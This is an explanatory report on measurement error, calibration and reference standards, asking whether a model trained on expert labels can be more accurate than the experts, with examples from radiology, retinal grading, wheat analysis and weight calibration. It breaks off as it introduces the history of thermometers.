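# Can a model calibrated to human expert labels be more accurate than the experts?

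## What do "accurate", "calibrated" and "reference standard" mean?

Many machine-learning models learn from examples labelled by human experts. For instance, an ophthalmologist grades thousands of retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease, and engineers fit a model to match those grades as closely as possible. The practice is older than machine learning, since chemists have long fitted quick instruments to the results of slower laboratory analyses. In both settings, people have asked whether the fitted method can be more accurate than the measurements it was fitted to. A common argument is that it can't, because it learns only from those measurements and must reproduce their mistakes. The usual reply is that some mistakes cancel out over many examples. The answer depends on which meaning of "accurate" is used, and distinguishing these meanings requires a few terms from metrology,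 the science of measurement.

### True values and errors

Most of the definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. Its entry *true quantity value* defines a true value as one consistent with the definition of the quantity. The entry *true value (of a quantity)* (2001) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical terms, defines it more plainly as the value that a perfect measurement would give. No measurement is perfect, so JCGM treats true values as unknowable in practice, and for some quantities it is doubtful whether a true value exists apart from the measuring procedure. People instead use a reference value, which they agree to treat as correct when they adjust or check another measurement. A collection of such values, or the procedure that yields them, is a reference standard. Machine-learning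 researchers often call this "ground truth", an unfortunate term because reference values can be wrong.

The error of a measurement is the measured value minus the true value. Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging many repeated measurements. (JCGM calls this systematic error and uses "bias" for an estimate of it, but most statisticians ignore the distinction.) Random error is the part that varies from one repetition to the next. The entry *random error* from IUPAC, the international chemists' union, defines it as one result minus the mean of infinitely many results, so it averages to zero by definition. For example, a radiologist who always places the measuring cursor a little outside the edge of a tumour introduces bias, and an unsteady hand adds random error.

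Precision is the closeness of repeated measurements to one another, so it concerns only random error. In its entry for *measurement precision*, JCGM warns that people sometimes wrongly use the word to mean accuracy. JCGM defines *measurement accuracy* as closeness to a true value, and a measurement is more accurate when its error is smaller.

JCGM does not give accuracy a number. Statisticians usually do, and their commonest choice for quantities on a numerical scale is the mean squared error: take each error, square it, and average the squares. It splits neatly into the two parts. Write a measurement as x = t + b + e, where t is the true value, b the bias and e the random error, whose average is zero and whose variance is s². The error is then x − t = b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Now average over many repetitions. The middle term vanishes because e averages to zero, and the average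 of e² is the variance. What remains is

mean squared error = b² + s²

or bias squared plus variance.

As an invented example of the formula, suppose a lesion on a scan is 20 mm across and two readers each measure it five times. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each reader's five measurements are representative of that reader's long-run measurements.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
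| Readings (mm) | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 17, 18, 20, 22, 23 |
| Average reading (mm) | 22 | 20 |
| Bias (mm) | 2 | 0 |
| Variance (mm²) | 2 | 5.2 |
| Mean squared error (mm²) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 5.2 = 5.2 |

A direct calculation gives the same result as the formula. Reader A's errors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm, their squares add up to 30, and 30 divided by five is 6. Reader A is much more precise than the other reader but slightly less accurate, because Reader A's readings cluster around the wrong value.

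If a reader takes n separate readings and reports their mean, the variance falls to s²/n but the bias does not change. Averaging therefore widens the gap between the two readers' errors. With ten readings, Reader B's mean squared error drops from 5.2 to 0.52, while Reader A's drops only from 6 to 4.2 and can't fall below 4 however many readings are added. According to JCGM, an average or median of repeated readings usually has a lower uncertainty than a single reading.

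Whether an error counts as bias or random error depends on what changes between repeated measurements. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a standard for laboratories, distinguishes repeatability conditions, in which everything that could influence the result stays constant, from reproducibility conditions, in which some or all of it varies. For example, some radiologists in a hospital might draw their outlines generously and others tightly, with these habits averaging out across the department. For any one radiologist, the habit is a bias because it persists however many times that person repeats the work. If the hospital sends each scan to a radiologist at random, the habit varies from scan to scan and behaves as random error. Only a habit that the whole department shares remains a bias of the department.

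Many expert labels are categories, such as "mild" or "severe", and the formula does not apply to them in this simple form. People then measure accuracy by the share of cases labeled correctly, or by sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a reader catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the reader clears). Both kinds of error still occur. A grader who mistakes dust on the camera lens for burst blood vessels will keep doing so, while one who missed a tiny lesion at the end of a long shift might well see it on a second look.

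According to ISO, "accuracy" once covered only systematic effects, for which its standard now uses "trueness", and came to include random effects because many people expected it to. ISO measures trueness against a "true or accepted reference value", which lets the reference stand in for the truth. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition, also describes accuracy in terms of reference values, with true values as a special case. This is practical for a laboratory with a good reference, but a wrong reference makes correct results look wrong. Suppose Reader A's reading of 23 mm is recorded as the reference value for the lesion, which is actually 20 mm. A method that returns 20 mm then appears to be wrong by 3 mm, and Reader A appears to be perfect. If accuracy means closeness to the reference, no model can be more accurate than the experts whose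 labels are the reference. The question is open only if accuracy means closeness to the true value, so this report uses "accurate" in that sense from here on.

### Calibration

Calibrating a method means fitting its output to reference values. JCGM describes two steps. The operator first measures items whose values are already available from a standard and works out how the instrument's readings relate to those values. The operator then uses that relation to turn new readings into results. For example, a grain laboratory determines the protein content of several hundred wheat samples by chemical analysis, records how the same samples absorb near-infrared light, and fits an equation that gives protein from absorption. The laboratory can then measure protein in new samples without chemical analysis. The chemical analysis is the primary method, which supplies the reference values, and the infrared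 instrument is the secondary method, which is fitted to them.

Training a neural network on expert labels has the same structure. The labels correspond to the chemical results and the photograph to the absorbed light, but the fitted equation has millions of adjustable numbers instead of a handful. The experts are the primary method and the model is the secondary one.

"Primary" here describes a role and doesn't guarantee quality. In chemistry, IUPAC does require quality of a *reference method*, which must have small estimated inaccuracies, as demonstrated by direct comparison with a definitive method or a primary reference material. Medical experts often cannot make such a comparison. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, point out that many clinical situations have no gold standard, and that a radiologist's interpretation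 is often the only workable reference for a chest X-ray. The order of the methods still matters to metrologists, because under JCGM's *calibration hierarchy*, uncertainty necessarily increases along a sequence of calibrations. The argument against the fitted model starts from this rule.

Forecasters and machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" to describe probabilities that match how often events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. This property has little to do with fitting an instrument, and it does not guarantee much accuracy. If one retina in ten shows disease, a model that gives a 10 per cent probability of disease for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish diseased retinas from healthy ones. In this report's question, "calibrated" has the measurement sense,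 meaning that someone fitted the model to the experts' labels.

### Expert labels as a reference standard

A reference standard for medical images can come from sources other than people's readings of the images. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer for radiologists, lists alternatives including tissue examination, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan and clinical outcomes. Researchers often use expert readings anyway. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a review of models that look for optic nerve swelling caused by pressure in the skull, counted twelve studies in which eye specialists or other expert clinicians set the standard, and only one that used brain imaging or a direct measurement of the pressure. For macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age, *Performance and Clinical Utility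 of Deep Learning* found that nearly every study it reviewed used human grading as the reference standard.

Experts disagree, so researchers need a rule for turning several opinions into one label. The simplest option is to ask only one expert, but the label then includes that expert's bias and random error. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to combine the opinions of several experts. In a majority vote, three or more experts work independently and the most common answer becomes the label. In arbitration, two or more work independently and another expert, usually a senior one, decides where they differ. In adjudication, three or more work independently and then discuss each disagreement until they all accept one answer, which is called the adjudicated label.

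These procedures give different labels. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then by adjudication. If the adjudicated grade is taken as correct, individual specialists caught between 74.4 and 82.1 per cent of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1 per cent, and the remaining 11.9 per cent were found only in discussion. Much of the discussion was about marks from dust or the lens that look like disease, and about the exact border between two grades, which the specialists had initially drawn in different places.

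Duggan and colleagues compared the procedures on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read every image, and the researchers measured agreement between the panels using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance. For fractures, agreement was 0.51 between individual readers, 0.64 between majority votes and 0.74 between adjudicated panels. It was highest, at 0.75, under a rule that counted a fracture as present if any one of the three readers had seen it. This is because radiologists overlook subtle fractures but rarely dispute one that a colleague points out, and a majority vote discards a fracture that only one reader noticed. For nodules, where readers also disagree about what counts as one, the majority votes agreed slightly better (0.37) than the adjudicated panels did (0.33).

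Such figures measure a label's precision but not its bias, since two panels with the same training can agree and both be wrong. Discussion can even add bias if the most vocal panel member sways the others, so Duggan and colleagues had their radiologists exchange comments anonymously.

### More accurate than which experts?

"The experts" in the question could mean one typical expert, the best expert available, the majority of a group, or an adjudicated panel. Krause and colleagues reported enough to compare a single model with all four. They had three general ophthalmologists grade the same photographs as the three retina specialists, then scored the model and the graders against the adjudicated grade using weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and a miss by several grades lowers the score far more than a miss by one.

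| Grades from | Agreement with the adjudicated grade (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Individual retina specialists | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 0.87 |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 0.91 |
| The model | 0.84 |

The model did as well as the best ophthalmologist and scored within the specialists' range, below the top specialist. Both majority votes did better than the model. Krause and colleagues concluded only that it was on par with individual doctors, and with three doctors in each group, the data would hardly support a stronger conclusion. The comparison also somewhat favours the specialists, because the same three people settled the adjudicated grades, so each was partly graded against their own judgment.

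The model's training grades came from people other than these experts, namely a screening programme's graders and other ophthalmologists, and were not adjudicated. The researchers used adjudicated grades only to tune and test the model. A model can therefore outperform the experts who labelled its training data and still perform worse than the experts whose grades are used to test it.

Even "one expert" is imprecise, because experts differ. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, the first and second graders in a screening programme scored kappas of 0.66 and 0.84 against the same final grades, so a model at 0.75 would have beaten only the first grader. (The model in that study scored 0.47.) *Comparison of alternative measurement methods*, a protocol from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for testing a new laboratory method against an established one, similarly advises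 against giving the work to unusually skilled staff, because their results would make the method look more precise than it is when ordinary staff use it. Comparison with the best expert is a harder test, but whoever comes top of a small group on one set of cases owes some of that position to luck and may not come top on the next set.

In a study like that of Krause and colleagues, the adjudicated panel is both a competitor and the reference standard. Its agreement with itself is 1, so no model can score higher, whatever the actual condition of the patients' eyes. The same is true of less careful labels when they are used this way. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 131 studies of approved software for reading eye images. In 29 of them, researchers compared the software with human performance and had no additional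 reference standard. In such a study the software can at best match the humans, and every case in which it was right and they were wrong counts as an error by the software.

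## Why is a calibrated method said to be no better than its reference?

The argument starts from JCGM's rule that uncertainty "necessarily increases along the sequence of calibrations", which is uncontroversial in metrology. Uncertainty here can be read as a standard deviation, which describes how far a stated value is likely to be from the true one. For example, a national laboratory calibrates a company's best weight, and the company uses that weight to calibrate its everyday weights, then uses those to check its factory scales. Each step adds some uncertainty, so the scales can't be as trustworthy as the national standard. If a model fitted to expert labels is one more step in such a chain, it can't be as accurate as the experts.

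### The chain of weights

Suppose a laboratory owns a standard weight whose assigned value is uncertain by 0.3 mg. To find the mass of a second weight, it puts both on a comparator, a balance that shows the difference between two masses. A guide to measurement models from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, gives the second weight's mass as

m_w = m_r − Δm

where m_r is the mass of the standard and Δm is the difference that the comparator shows. If the standard's assigned value is wrong by e_r and the comparator by e_c, the result is wrong by e_r − e_c. The two errors have unrelated causes, so their variances add up, even though the formula subtracts one error from the other. With a comparison that is uncertain by 0.4 mg, the uncertainty u of the second weight is

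u = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5 mg

This uncertainty is larger than that of either the standard or the comparison. A third weight, compared with the second in the same way, would have an uncertainty of 0.64 mg, and a fourth, compared with the third, would have an uncertainty of 0.75 mg.

If the laboratory repeats the first comparison 16 times and averages the results, the comparison contributes 0.1 mg instead of 0.4 mg, and the total falls to 0.32 mg. Even a perfect comparison would leave 0.3 mg, because every repetition uses the same standard with the same error.

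Real calibrations add uncertainty in other ways too. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of gauge blocks, metal blocks of known length. A calibration certificate from the US standards institute NIST is valid only at exactly 20 °C. No laboratory can hold that temperature exactly, so each laboratory in the chain has to add an allowance for its own conditions to the certificate's uncertainty.

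The rule is about uncertainties, so individual cases can be exceptions. The comparator's error might happen to cancel the standard's error, giving the second weight a more accurate value than the standard's. But nobody would know this had happened or be able to count on it happening again.

The history of the kilogram shows how an error passes down such a chain. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) rarely used the cylinder itself, and calibrated other countries' standards with a set of working weights instead. In 2014 the bureau compared the working weights with the cylinder for the first time in 22 years and found them lighter than their assigned values. According to the committee that supervises the bureau (CIPM, 2015), the unit of mass that the bureau maintained had changed by 35 µg over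 that period. In 2013 the bureau had estimated the unit's uncertainty at 7 µg.

Other laboratories had received the error and passed it on. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from Germany's metrology institute, gives corrections of about −4 µg for calibrations done in 2003 and −35 µg for those done in 2013. Exposing the error took a comparison with the cylinder itself. More weighings with the same working weights would not have revealed it. The bureau's repeated weighings in 2014 differed by only about 0.4 µg, and a shared error of 35 µg would not make them differ more. In its entry on *metrological traceability*, which means having a documented chain of calibrations back to a reference, JCGM warns that such a chain does not guarantee an absence of mistakes.

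### From weights to spectra and labels

JCGM allows the reference at the top of the chain to be a measurement procedure as well as a physical object. A laboratory's chemical analysis of wheat can therefore be the reference, and the near-infrared instrument calibrated to it seems to take the place of the second weight. In *NIRS Analysis Has Long and Credible History*, a 2008 article on the website of the seed company Pioneer, Mahanna concludes that because near-infrared analysis is a secondary method, its result "can never be more accurate than the primary reference method".

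Mahanna wanted farmers' nutritionists to stop blaming the instruments for errors that came from the chemistry, and he pointed out that the instruments do worst where the chemistry is least repeatable. Repeated analyses of crude protein have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, and a good instrument predicts protein with a standard error of about the same size. For fibre, the analyses vary by 1.0 to 1.5 points and the standard error might be 2 to 3. This pattern is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because the standard error measures the instrument's disagreement with the laboratory. Even a perfect instrument would have a large standard error if the laboratory's results were noisy.

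Coates called the rule "conventional wisdom" in *Is near infrared spectroscopy only as good as the laboratory reference values?* (2002). In *A partial least squares calibration model can never be more precise* (2014), Mortensen treated a version about precision as a recurring myth. Both added artificial noise to reference values and concluded that the rule is wrong for random errors.

People who work with labelled data have a similar idea, that the quality of the labels sets a ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on software that detects when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1 per cent of its test labels are correct. It calls this a label-noise ceiling, because a model that scored much higher would have to be agreeing with mistakes in the labels. (The estimate is rough. It rests on 197 clips that one listener checked, and that listener got three of them wrong.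 The best model scored 86.13 per cent, so the ceiling was not what held it back.)

As with any flawed reference, the ceiling applies only to the measured score, so a model that was right about every clip would still score 97.1 per cent.

A more general form of the argument does without instruments and chains altogether and is about evidence. The labels are all that the model ever learns about the target, so it can't know more about the target than the labels do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, begin with this expectation. Generative models learn only to imitate the distribution of their training data, so when humans produced the data, "we may not expect" the model to outperform them. (They then report a chess model that sometimes played better than everyone in its training games, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, sort such cases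 into three kinds.)

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related argument about systems that learn from rewards (quoted in Antonelli, 2025). They write that having an expert judge each action usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. The reward then depends on the expert's opinion instead of the action's result, so a good action that the expert dislikes earns nothing.

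Information theory has a theorem that seems to support the general argument, the data-processing inequality. Let T be the truth, L the labels, and M anything that someone computes from the labels alone. Then

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; L)

where I(T; M) is the information that M carries about T. Engineers can process the labels however they like, but the result can't carry more information about the truth than the labels did.

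### What the argument takes for granted

All these versions assume that the quantity has a true value, that only the reference values provide information about it, that all later readings share the reference's error, and that the calibrated method is compared with the reference's assigned value rather than with one routine reading by the reference method. These assumptions are reasonable for weights but less so for models.

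A measurement can be called accurate only in relation to a true value. Phillips and colleagues describe a drilled hole that isn't perfectly round. A micrometer measures the distance between two points on its wall, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the widest cylinder that will fit. These methods give three different diameters, and better instruments would not make them agree, because each method measures a different quantity. Nobody can say which result is most accurate until someone decides which diameter to measure.

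A missing reference is a different problem. Brian Smith, in a 2020 column for *Cannabis Science and Technology*, argues that cannabis has no true potency values because no standard reference materials exist for it, and that nobody can therefore determine the accuracy of any potency test. His point about accuracy fairly describes the laboratories' difficulty, but his claim that there are no true values doesn't follow, because a hemp plant contains some amount of the drug whether or not anyone sells a certified sample to check against.

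Even when weighing metal, laboratories often use information from outside the reference. When a laboratory compares a stainless steel kilogram with a platinum-iridium one, the steel weight is larger because it is less dense, so its centre is usually higher, where gravity is very slightly weaker. OIML's guide puts the resulting error at about −3 µg. A metrologist can correct for this error using knowledge of how gravity changes with height, which does not come from the standard's assigned value.

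The data-processing inequality limits anything computed from the labels alone, but models also have outside information. A model that grades a new retinal photograph uses the photograph itself, which is evidence about the patient's eye that doesn't depend on any expert's opinion. The model used the labels only to learn how to read photographs. The inequality still limits what the model can get from the photograph and the training data together, but that limit has no fixed relation to how well an expert would grade the same eye.

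### The part that is right

The argument is strongest in its assumption about a common error. If a standard weight is really 0.3 mg lighter than its certificate states, every weight compared with it gets a value that is 0.3 mg too high on average. Because there is only one standard, its whole error passes to everything below it in the calibration chain.

A fitted method usually has hundreds of reference values, each with an error of its own, but it still can't get rid of an error that they share. Write the chemist's result for wheat sample i as

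y_i = t_i + b + e_i

where t_i is the true protein content, b is a bias common to all the samples and e_i is the random error. The laboratory fits a straight line to these results by least squares, choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared differences from the results as small as possible. Now suppose b goes up by 0.5 percentage points. Every y_i goes up by 0.5, and the best line is the old line moved up by 0.5, since this leaves all the differences as they were. Every later prediction is then 0.5 higher as well. It makes no difference whether the laboratory used ten samples or ten million, and a neural network that can add a constant to its output has the same problem.

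The laboratory can't detect the bias from its own data either. Suppose a batch of wheat contains 12.5 per cent protein and the chemical analysis is correct. If the batch instead contained 12.0 per cent and the analysis read 0.5 points high, the laboratory would record the same protein value. If the instrument's absorption readings were also the same, the laboratory would fit the same equation. To tell the two cases apart, it needs something else, such as a sample of known composition or a physical theory of how much light protein absorbs.

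Unlike b, the random errors e_i push the line up in some places and down in others. An error that varies with something visible in the input, such as a grader's habit of mistaking dust for disease, isn't random in this sense, and the model can learn it much as it learns b.

### Assigned values and routine readings

The remaining assumption is that the fitted method has to be more accurate than the reference's assigned value. In the weighing example, the 0.3 mg uncertainty was for the standard's assigned value, which laboratories determine carefully. According to Phillips and colleagues, the best estimate is typically the mean of repeated measurements after all necessary corrections. Ordinary users of the same method, however, may measure something once and record the result.

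Suppose a single weighing by the laboratory's primary method has no bias and a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 mg. The laboratory weighed its standard 16 times and took the mean, which gave the uncertainty of 0.3 mg (1.2/√16). A customer brings in a new object. The laboratory could weigh it once by the primary method or compare it once with the second weight from the earlier example, using the same comparator.

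| Value | Uncertainty (mg) |
|---|---|
| Assigned value of the standard (mean of 16 weighings) | 0.3 |
| Second weight, compared once with the standard | 0.5 |
| New object, compared once with the second weight | 0.64 |
| New object, weighed once by the primary method | 1.2 |

The uncertainty grows at each step, from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.64 mg, as JCGM's rule requires. Yet the calibrated method gives the customer a value with about half the 1.2 mg uncertainty of a fresh reading by the primary method. This doesn't break the rule, because the rule doesn't cover the uncertainty of a fresh reading.

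The result depends on a steady comparator. If each comparison were uncertain by 1.2 mg, the value for the customer's object would be uncertain by 1.7 mg, and a single primary weighing would be better. A shared bias, however, does not reverse the result. If the primary method always read 2 mg high, the standard's value would be 2 mg too high, and so would the customer's value by either route. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, so it would be 4 + 0.41 = 4.41 mg² for the calibrated method and 4 + 1.44 = 5.44 mg² for the single primary weighing.

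The rule about calibration chains would apply if a model had to beat something like the average of many readings of the same scan. People who doubt that a model can be more accurate than a radiologist usually mean a radiologist's single routine reading of a new scan, and the rule doesn't cover that comparison.

The weights are a favourable example, though, because the laboratory weighed the same object 16 times. Experts often label each training image only once, so the model can only average across different images, and to do that it must learn which ones are alike. Mahanna recommends repeating the chemical analysis of each calibration sample to lower total error, which brings the reference values closer to assigned values. He also notes that near-infrared analysis is cheap enough for a laboratory to test many more subsamples on the same budget, which reduces the combined error from sampling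 and analysis. A farmer with a fixed budget might therefore get a more accurate figure for a load of feed from the secondary method than from the primary one, although Mahanna repeats his "never" in the paragraph just before.

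## Is there a truth apart from what the experts say?

In the examples with weights and wheat, there was a true answer that didn't depend on the experts. A sack of wheat contains a certain amount of protein whatever the laboratory reports, so a model's figure can be closer to that amount than the laboratory's. A radiologist who writes "tumour" likewise makes a claim about the patient's body, which a surgeon might later confirm or refute. But when a moderator marks a comment as offensive, there may be nothing to check the label against except other people's reactions.

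### Three possible targets

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan and records "tumour". People could compare a model's answer with what this radiologist said, with what radiologists in general would say, or with what is actually in the patient's lung. "More accurate than the expert" means something different in each case.

If the target is the radiologist's recorded verdict, she is right by definition and the model can at best match her. It can still do better than she would on a second reading. Suppose she would see a tumour in this scan on 80 per cent of fresh readings. A model that always answers "tumour" for this scan has a probability of 0.8 of matching whatever she recorded. Her own second reading matches only if she says "tumour" both times or "no tumour" both times, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More generally, if p is the probability of her usual answer, a model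 that always gives that answer has an advantage of

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive whenever she leans one way without being certain.

The target could instead be the majority verdict of a very large panel, such as every qualified radiologist in the country. If 70 per cent of them would say a scan shows a tumour, a radiologist picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority. A model that has learned how radiologists usually judge scans might agree with the majority every time. But the model can't be more accurate than the panel, because the panel's verdict is the target.

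In a large panel, individual slips and quirks cancel out, but any mistake that most members share remains. People sometimes imagine an ideal panel instead, with unlimited time and the patient's full history. The more knowledge and care they imagine it having, the closer its verdict comes to the truth, and if they imagine that it never errs, "the panel's verdict" just means "the truth". Anyone who appeals to an ideal panel therefore has to say what makes it ideal.

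If the target is the state of the patient's lung, the expert, the panel and the model can all be wrong. If scar tissue misled the 70 per cent who reported a tumour and there is none, the 30 per cent who disagreed were right about the patient. A model that followed the majority was wrong about the patient, even though it predicted the panel's verdict correctly.

| Target | Can a model be more accurate than one expert? | Can it be more accurate than a large panel? |
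|---|---|---|
| One expert's recorded verdict | No, but it can match the verdict more often than the expert's second reading does | Yes, if it predicts this expert better than the panel does |
| Verdict of a very large panel | Yes, if it agrees with the majority more often than the expert does | No |
| State of the world | Yes | Yes |

Even a state of the world needs a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Paul Teller argues that even the quantities of physics have no exact values in reality. "The velocity of sound in air", for example, assumes air of uniform composition, temperature and pressure, which doesn't exist. Similarly, no natural fact determines exactly how many abnormal cells make a tumour. This rarely matters when most patients clearly have a tumour or clearly don't, but it matters more for grades of severity. A single grade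 depends on both the state of the eye and the definition of the grade. The retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues discussed whether a mark was dust, which is a question about the eye, and where the border between two grades lay, which is partly a decision about how to use a word.

### When a procedure defines the quantity

Some quantities have no true value apart from a measuring procedure. Feed laboratories, for example, measure neutral detergent fibre by boiling ground feed in a neutral detergent solution under standard conditions, then filtering, drying and weighing the residue. The residue is mostly cellulose, hemicellulose and lignin, but the fibre is defined as whatever this procedure leaves behind, not as a particular substance in the plant. An acid detergent also dissolves most of the hemicellulose and so gives a lower figure, but the two figures don't conflict because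 each is defined by a different procedure.

In the 1920s the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that scientific concepts in general get their meaning from such operations, a view known as operationalism. Most philosophers have since rejected it. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable, since a procedure can't be wrong about a quantity it defines. This isn't a problem for detergent fibre, which chemists define by convention. But operationalism is a poor account of length or temperature, because scientists keep replacing methods with ones they consider more accurate, and under operationalism the new method would measure a different quantity.

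The automatic reliability belongs to the procedure, however, and a single run can still miss the procedure's long-run result. Write the result of one run as

x = μ + e

where μ is the average over endlessly many correct runs and e is the random error, with variance s². For an operationally defined quantity, μ takes the place of the true value. A model's prediction m is closer to it than a typical run if (m − μ)² is less than s². Suppose the standard deviation of repeated analyses is 1.2 percentage points, which is within Mahanna's range for fibre. If the feed's long-run result is 40.0 per cent and a model predicts 40.6, the model's squared error is 0.36, against an average of 1.44 for a single run. The laboratory would need to average four runs to do as well, since 1.44/4 = 0.36, and with more than four it would usually beat the model.

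A laboratory can also measure such a quantity wrongly. If it boils its samples for half the required time, it isn't following the procedure that defines the fibre, so its results are biased even if they agree closely with one another.

The same reasoning applies to offensiveness if people define it by a procedure. Suppose an online platform defines it as the share of its adult users who would call a remark offensive, and for one remark the share is 30 per cent. The platform can't ask everybody, so it asks five adult users at random. The panel's figure can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, so it is always at least 10 points off. Its standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7/5), or about 20 points. A model trained on ratings of thousands of other remarks might predict 38 per cent, which is 8 points off and closer than any panel of five could come. If the platform used a majority vote instead,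 about 16 per cent of such panels would label the remark offensive, although most users wouldn't.

The model can't show that the users are wrong. Someone who thinks a remark is degrading even though only 30 per cent of users object is proposing a different target. Philosophers of psychology have a similar dispute about attributes such as intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On his view, a valid offensiveness score would require something distinct from users' reactions that causes them. Elina Vessonen defends a moderate operationalism, which she considers compatible with a cautious realism. The platform can calculate the percentage of users who object without settling this dispute.

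### When the label is a proxy

A label can accurately record an outcome that differs from what people want to know. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) call this mismatch a "construct gap" in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. One of their examples, from work by Obermeyer and colleagues, is a model that predicts patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their healthcare needs. In the United States, Black patients often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A model that predicts costs well may therefore prioritize healthier white patients over sicker Black patients.

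The main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, and they want to know whether a child is at risk. But the models they use predict only whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Many children at risk stay at home because the family gets some other kind of help.

The gap between being at risk and being removed can reverse which of a model and a call worker looks more accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 calls concern children at risk, and the authorities later remove 8 of those children. A model flags exactly those 8. A call worker flags 18 of the 20 children at risk, including all 8 who are removed, and also flags 5 children who are not at risk.

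| Judged by | Model: calls classified correctly | Call worker: calls classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the home | 100 | 85 |
| Risk to the child | 88 | 93 |

Researchers often use later outcomes as an independent criterion, which is evidence about the truth that does not come from the experts who supplied the labels. But an outcome can be independent of the experts' opinions and still be less relevant to the question than those opinions. A model can therefore predict the recorded outcome perfectly and still be worse than a call worker at the task that matters.

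Outcomes have other faults too. A social worker's visit may reduce the danger to a child, in which case a correct warning looks like a false alarm. And if the call worker decides against an investigation, nobody finds out what it would have led to.

De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore combined the two sources. They trained a model to predict the call workers' past decisions, then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a prediction, to check whether each confident prediction rested on many workers' decisions or only a few. When it rested on many, they inferred that the experts would agree and used the experts' judgement as the training label. In all other cases they used the recorded outcome. The combined method was significantly more precise on cases that the call workers had treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals did not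 capture.

This works only if the experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that we cannot rule this out from the data alone.

### When disagreement is information

The spread between detergent fibre runs is only a nuisance that averaging removes, but the spread in some human labels may be part of what people want to know. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued that people often label the same item differently because they really see it differently, or because several answers are plausible. She argued that researchers should study this "human label variation" instead of removing it as noise.

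A majority vote labels a remark "not offensive" whether 2 per cent of people find it offensive or 40 per cent do. If the 40 per cent includes nearly everyone in the group that the remark is about, taking the majority discards the most useful information in the data. One remedy is to keep the whole distribution of answers and train the model to predict it. A person who answered "offensive" was then not wrong, because they correctly reported their own reaction. The model can be more accurate than that person only at a different task, which is predicting how everyone else will react.

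Even a distribution of yes-or-no answers may not capture some concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty have too many sides to put on a single scale without losing some of their meaning. "Offensive" might be another such concept, as it covers remarks that are crude, threatening or contemptuous. Two people may agree about whether a remark is each of these and still disagree about whether to label it offensive.

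Other disagreements come from mistakes, such as the fractures that some radiologists overlooked in the study by Duggan and colleagues. If only 40 per cent of readers notice a fracture, that figure reflects how often readers miss it more than whether the bone is broken. A rough way to identify mistakes is to check whether people withdraw their answer once they have seen what the others saw. Someone who missed a cracked rib usually will, but someone who finds a joke harmless may not. This test is imperfect because people also change their answers under social pressure.

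Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and asks researchers to assume that no true target exists "as a universally accessible object". Experts and non-experts then contribute several labels for each case, each only partly correct, and none is treated as definitive. Yang allows this assumption even where a target physically exists but nobody yet knows what it is, so that work can proceed. In one application, which involved finding bicycle lanes in street photographs, Yang took the position of a non-expert for whom no true target existed. But whether a city has set aside a strip of road for bicycles is a fact, even if the person labelling the photograph doesn't know it. The assumption is more plausible for labels such as "funny" or "insulting" than for "bicycle lane" or "tumour".

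### How people learned to correct their own sense of heat

Even where a true value exists, the reference may be the only way to reach it. A better method would then be hard to recognise, because it would seem to add nothing where it agreed with the reference and appear wrong where it disagreed. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied how people got past this difficulty in the history of thermometers.

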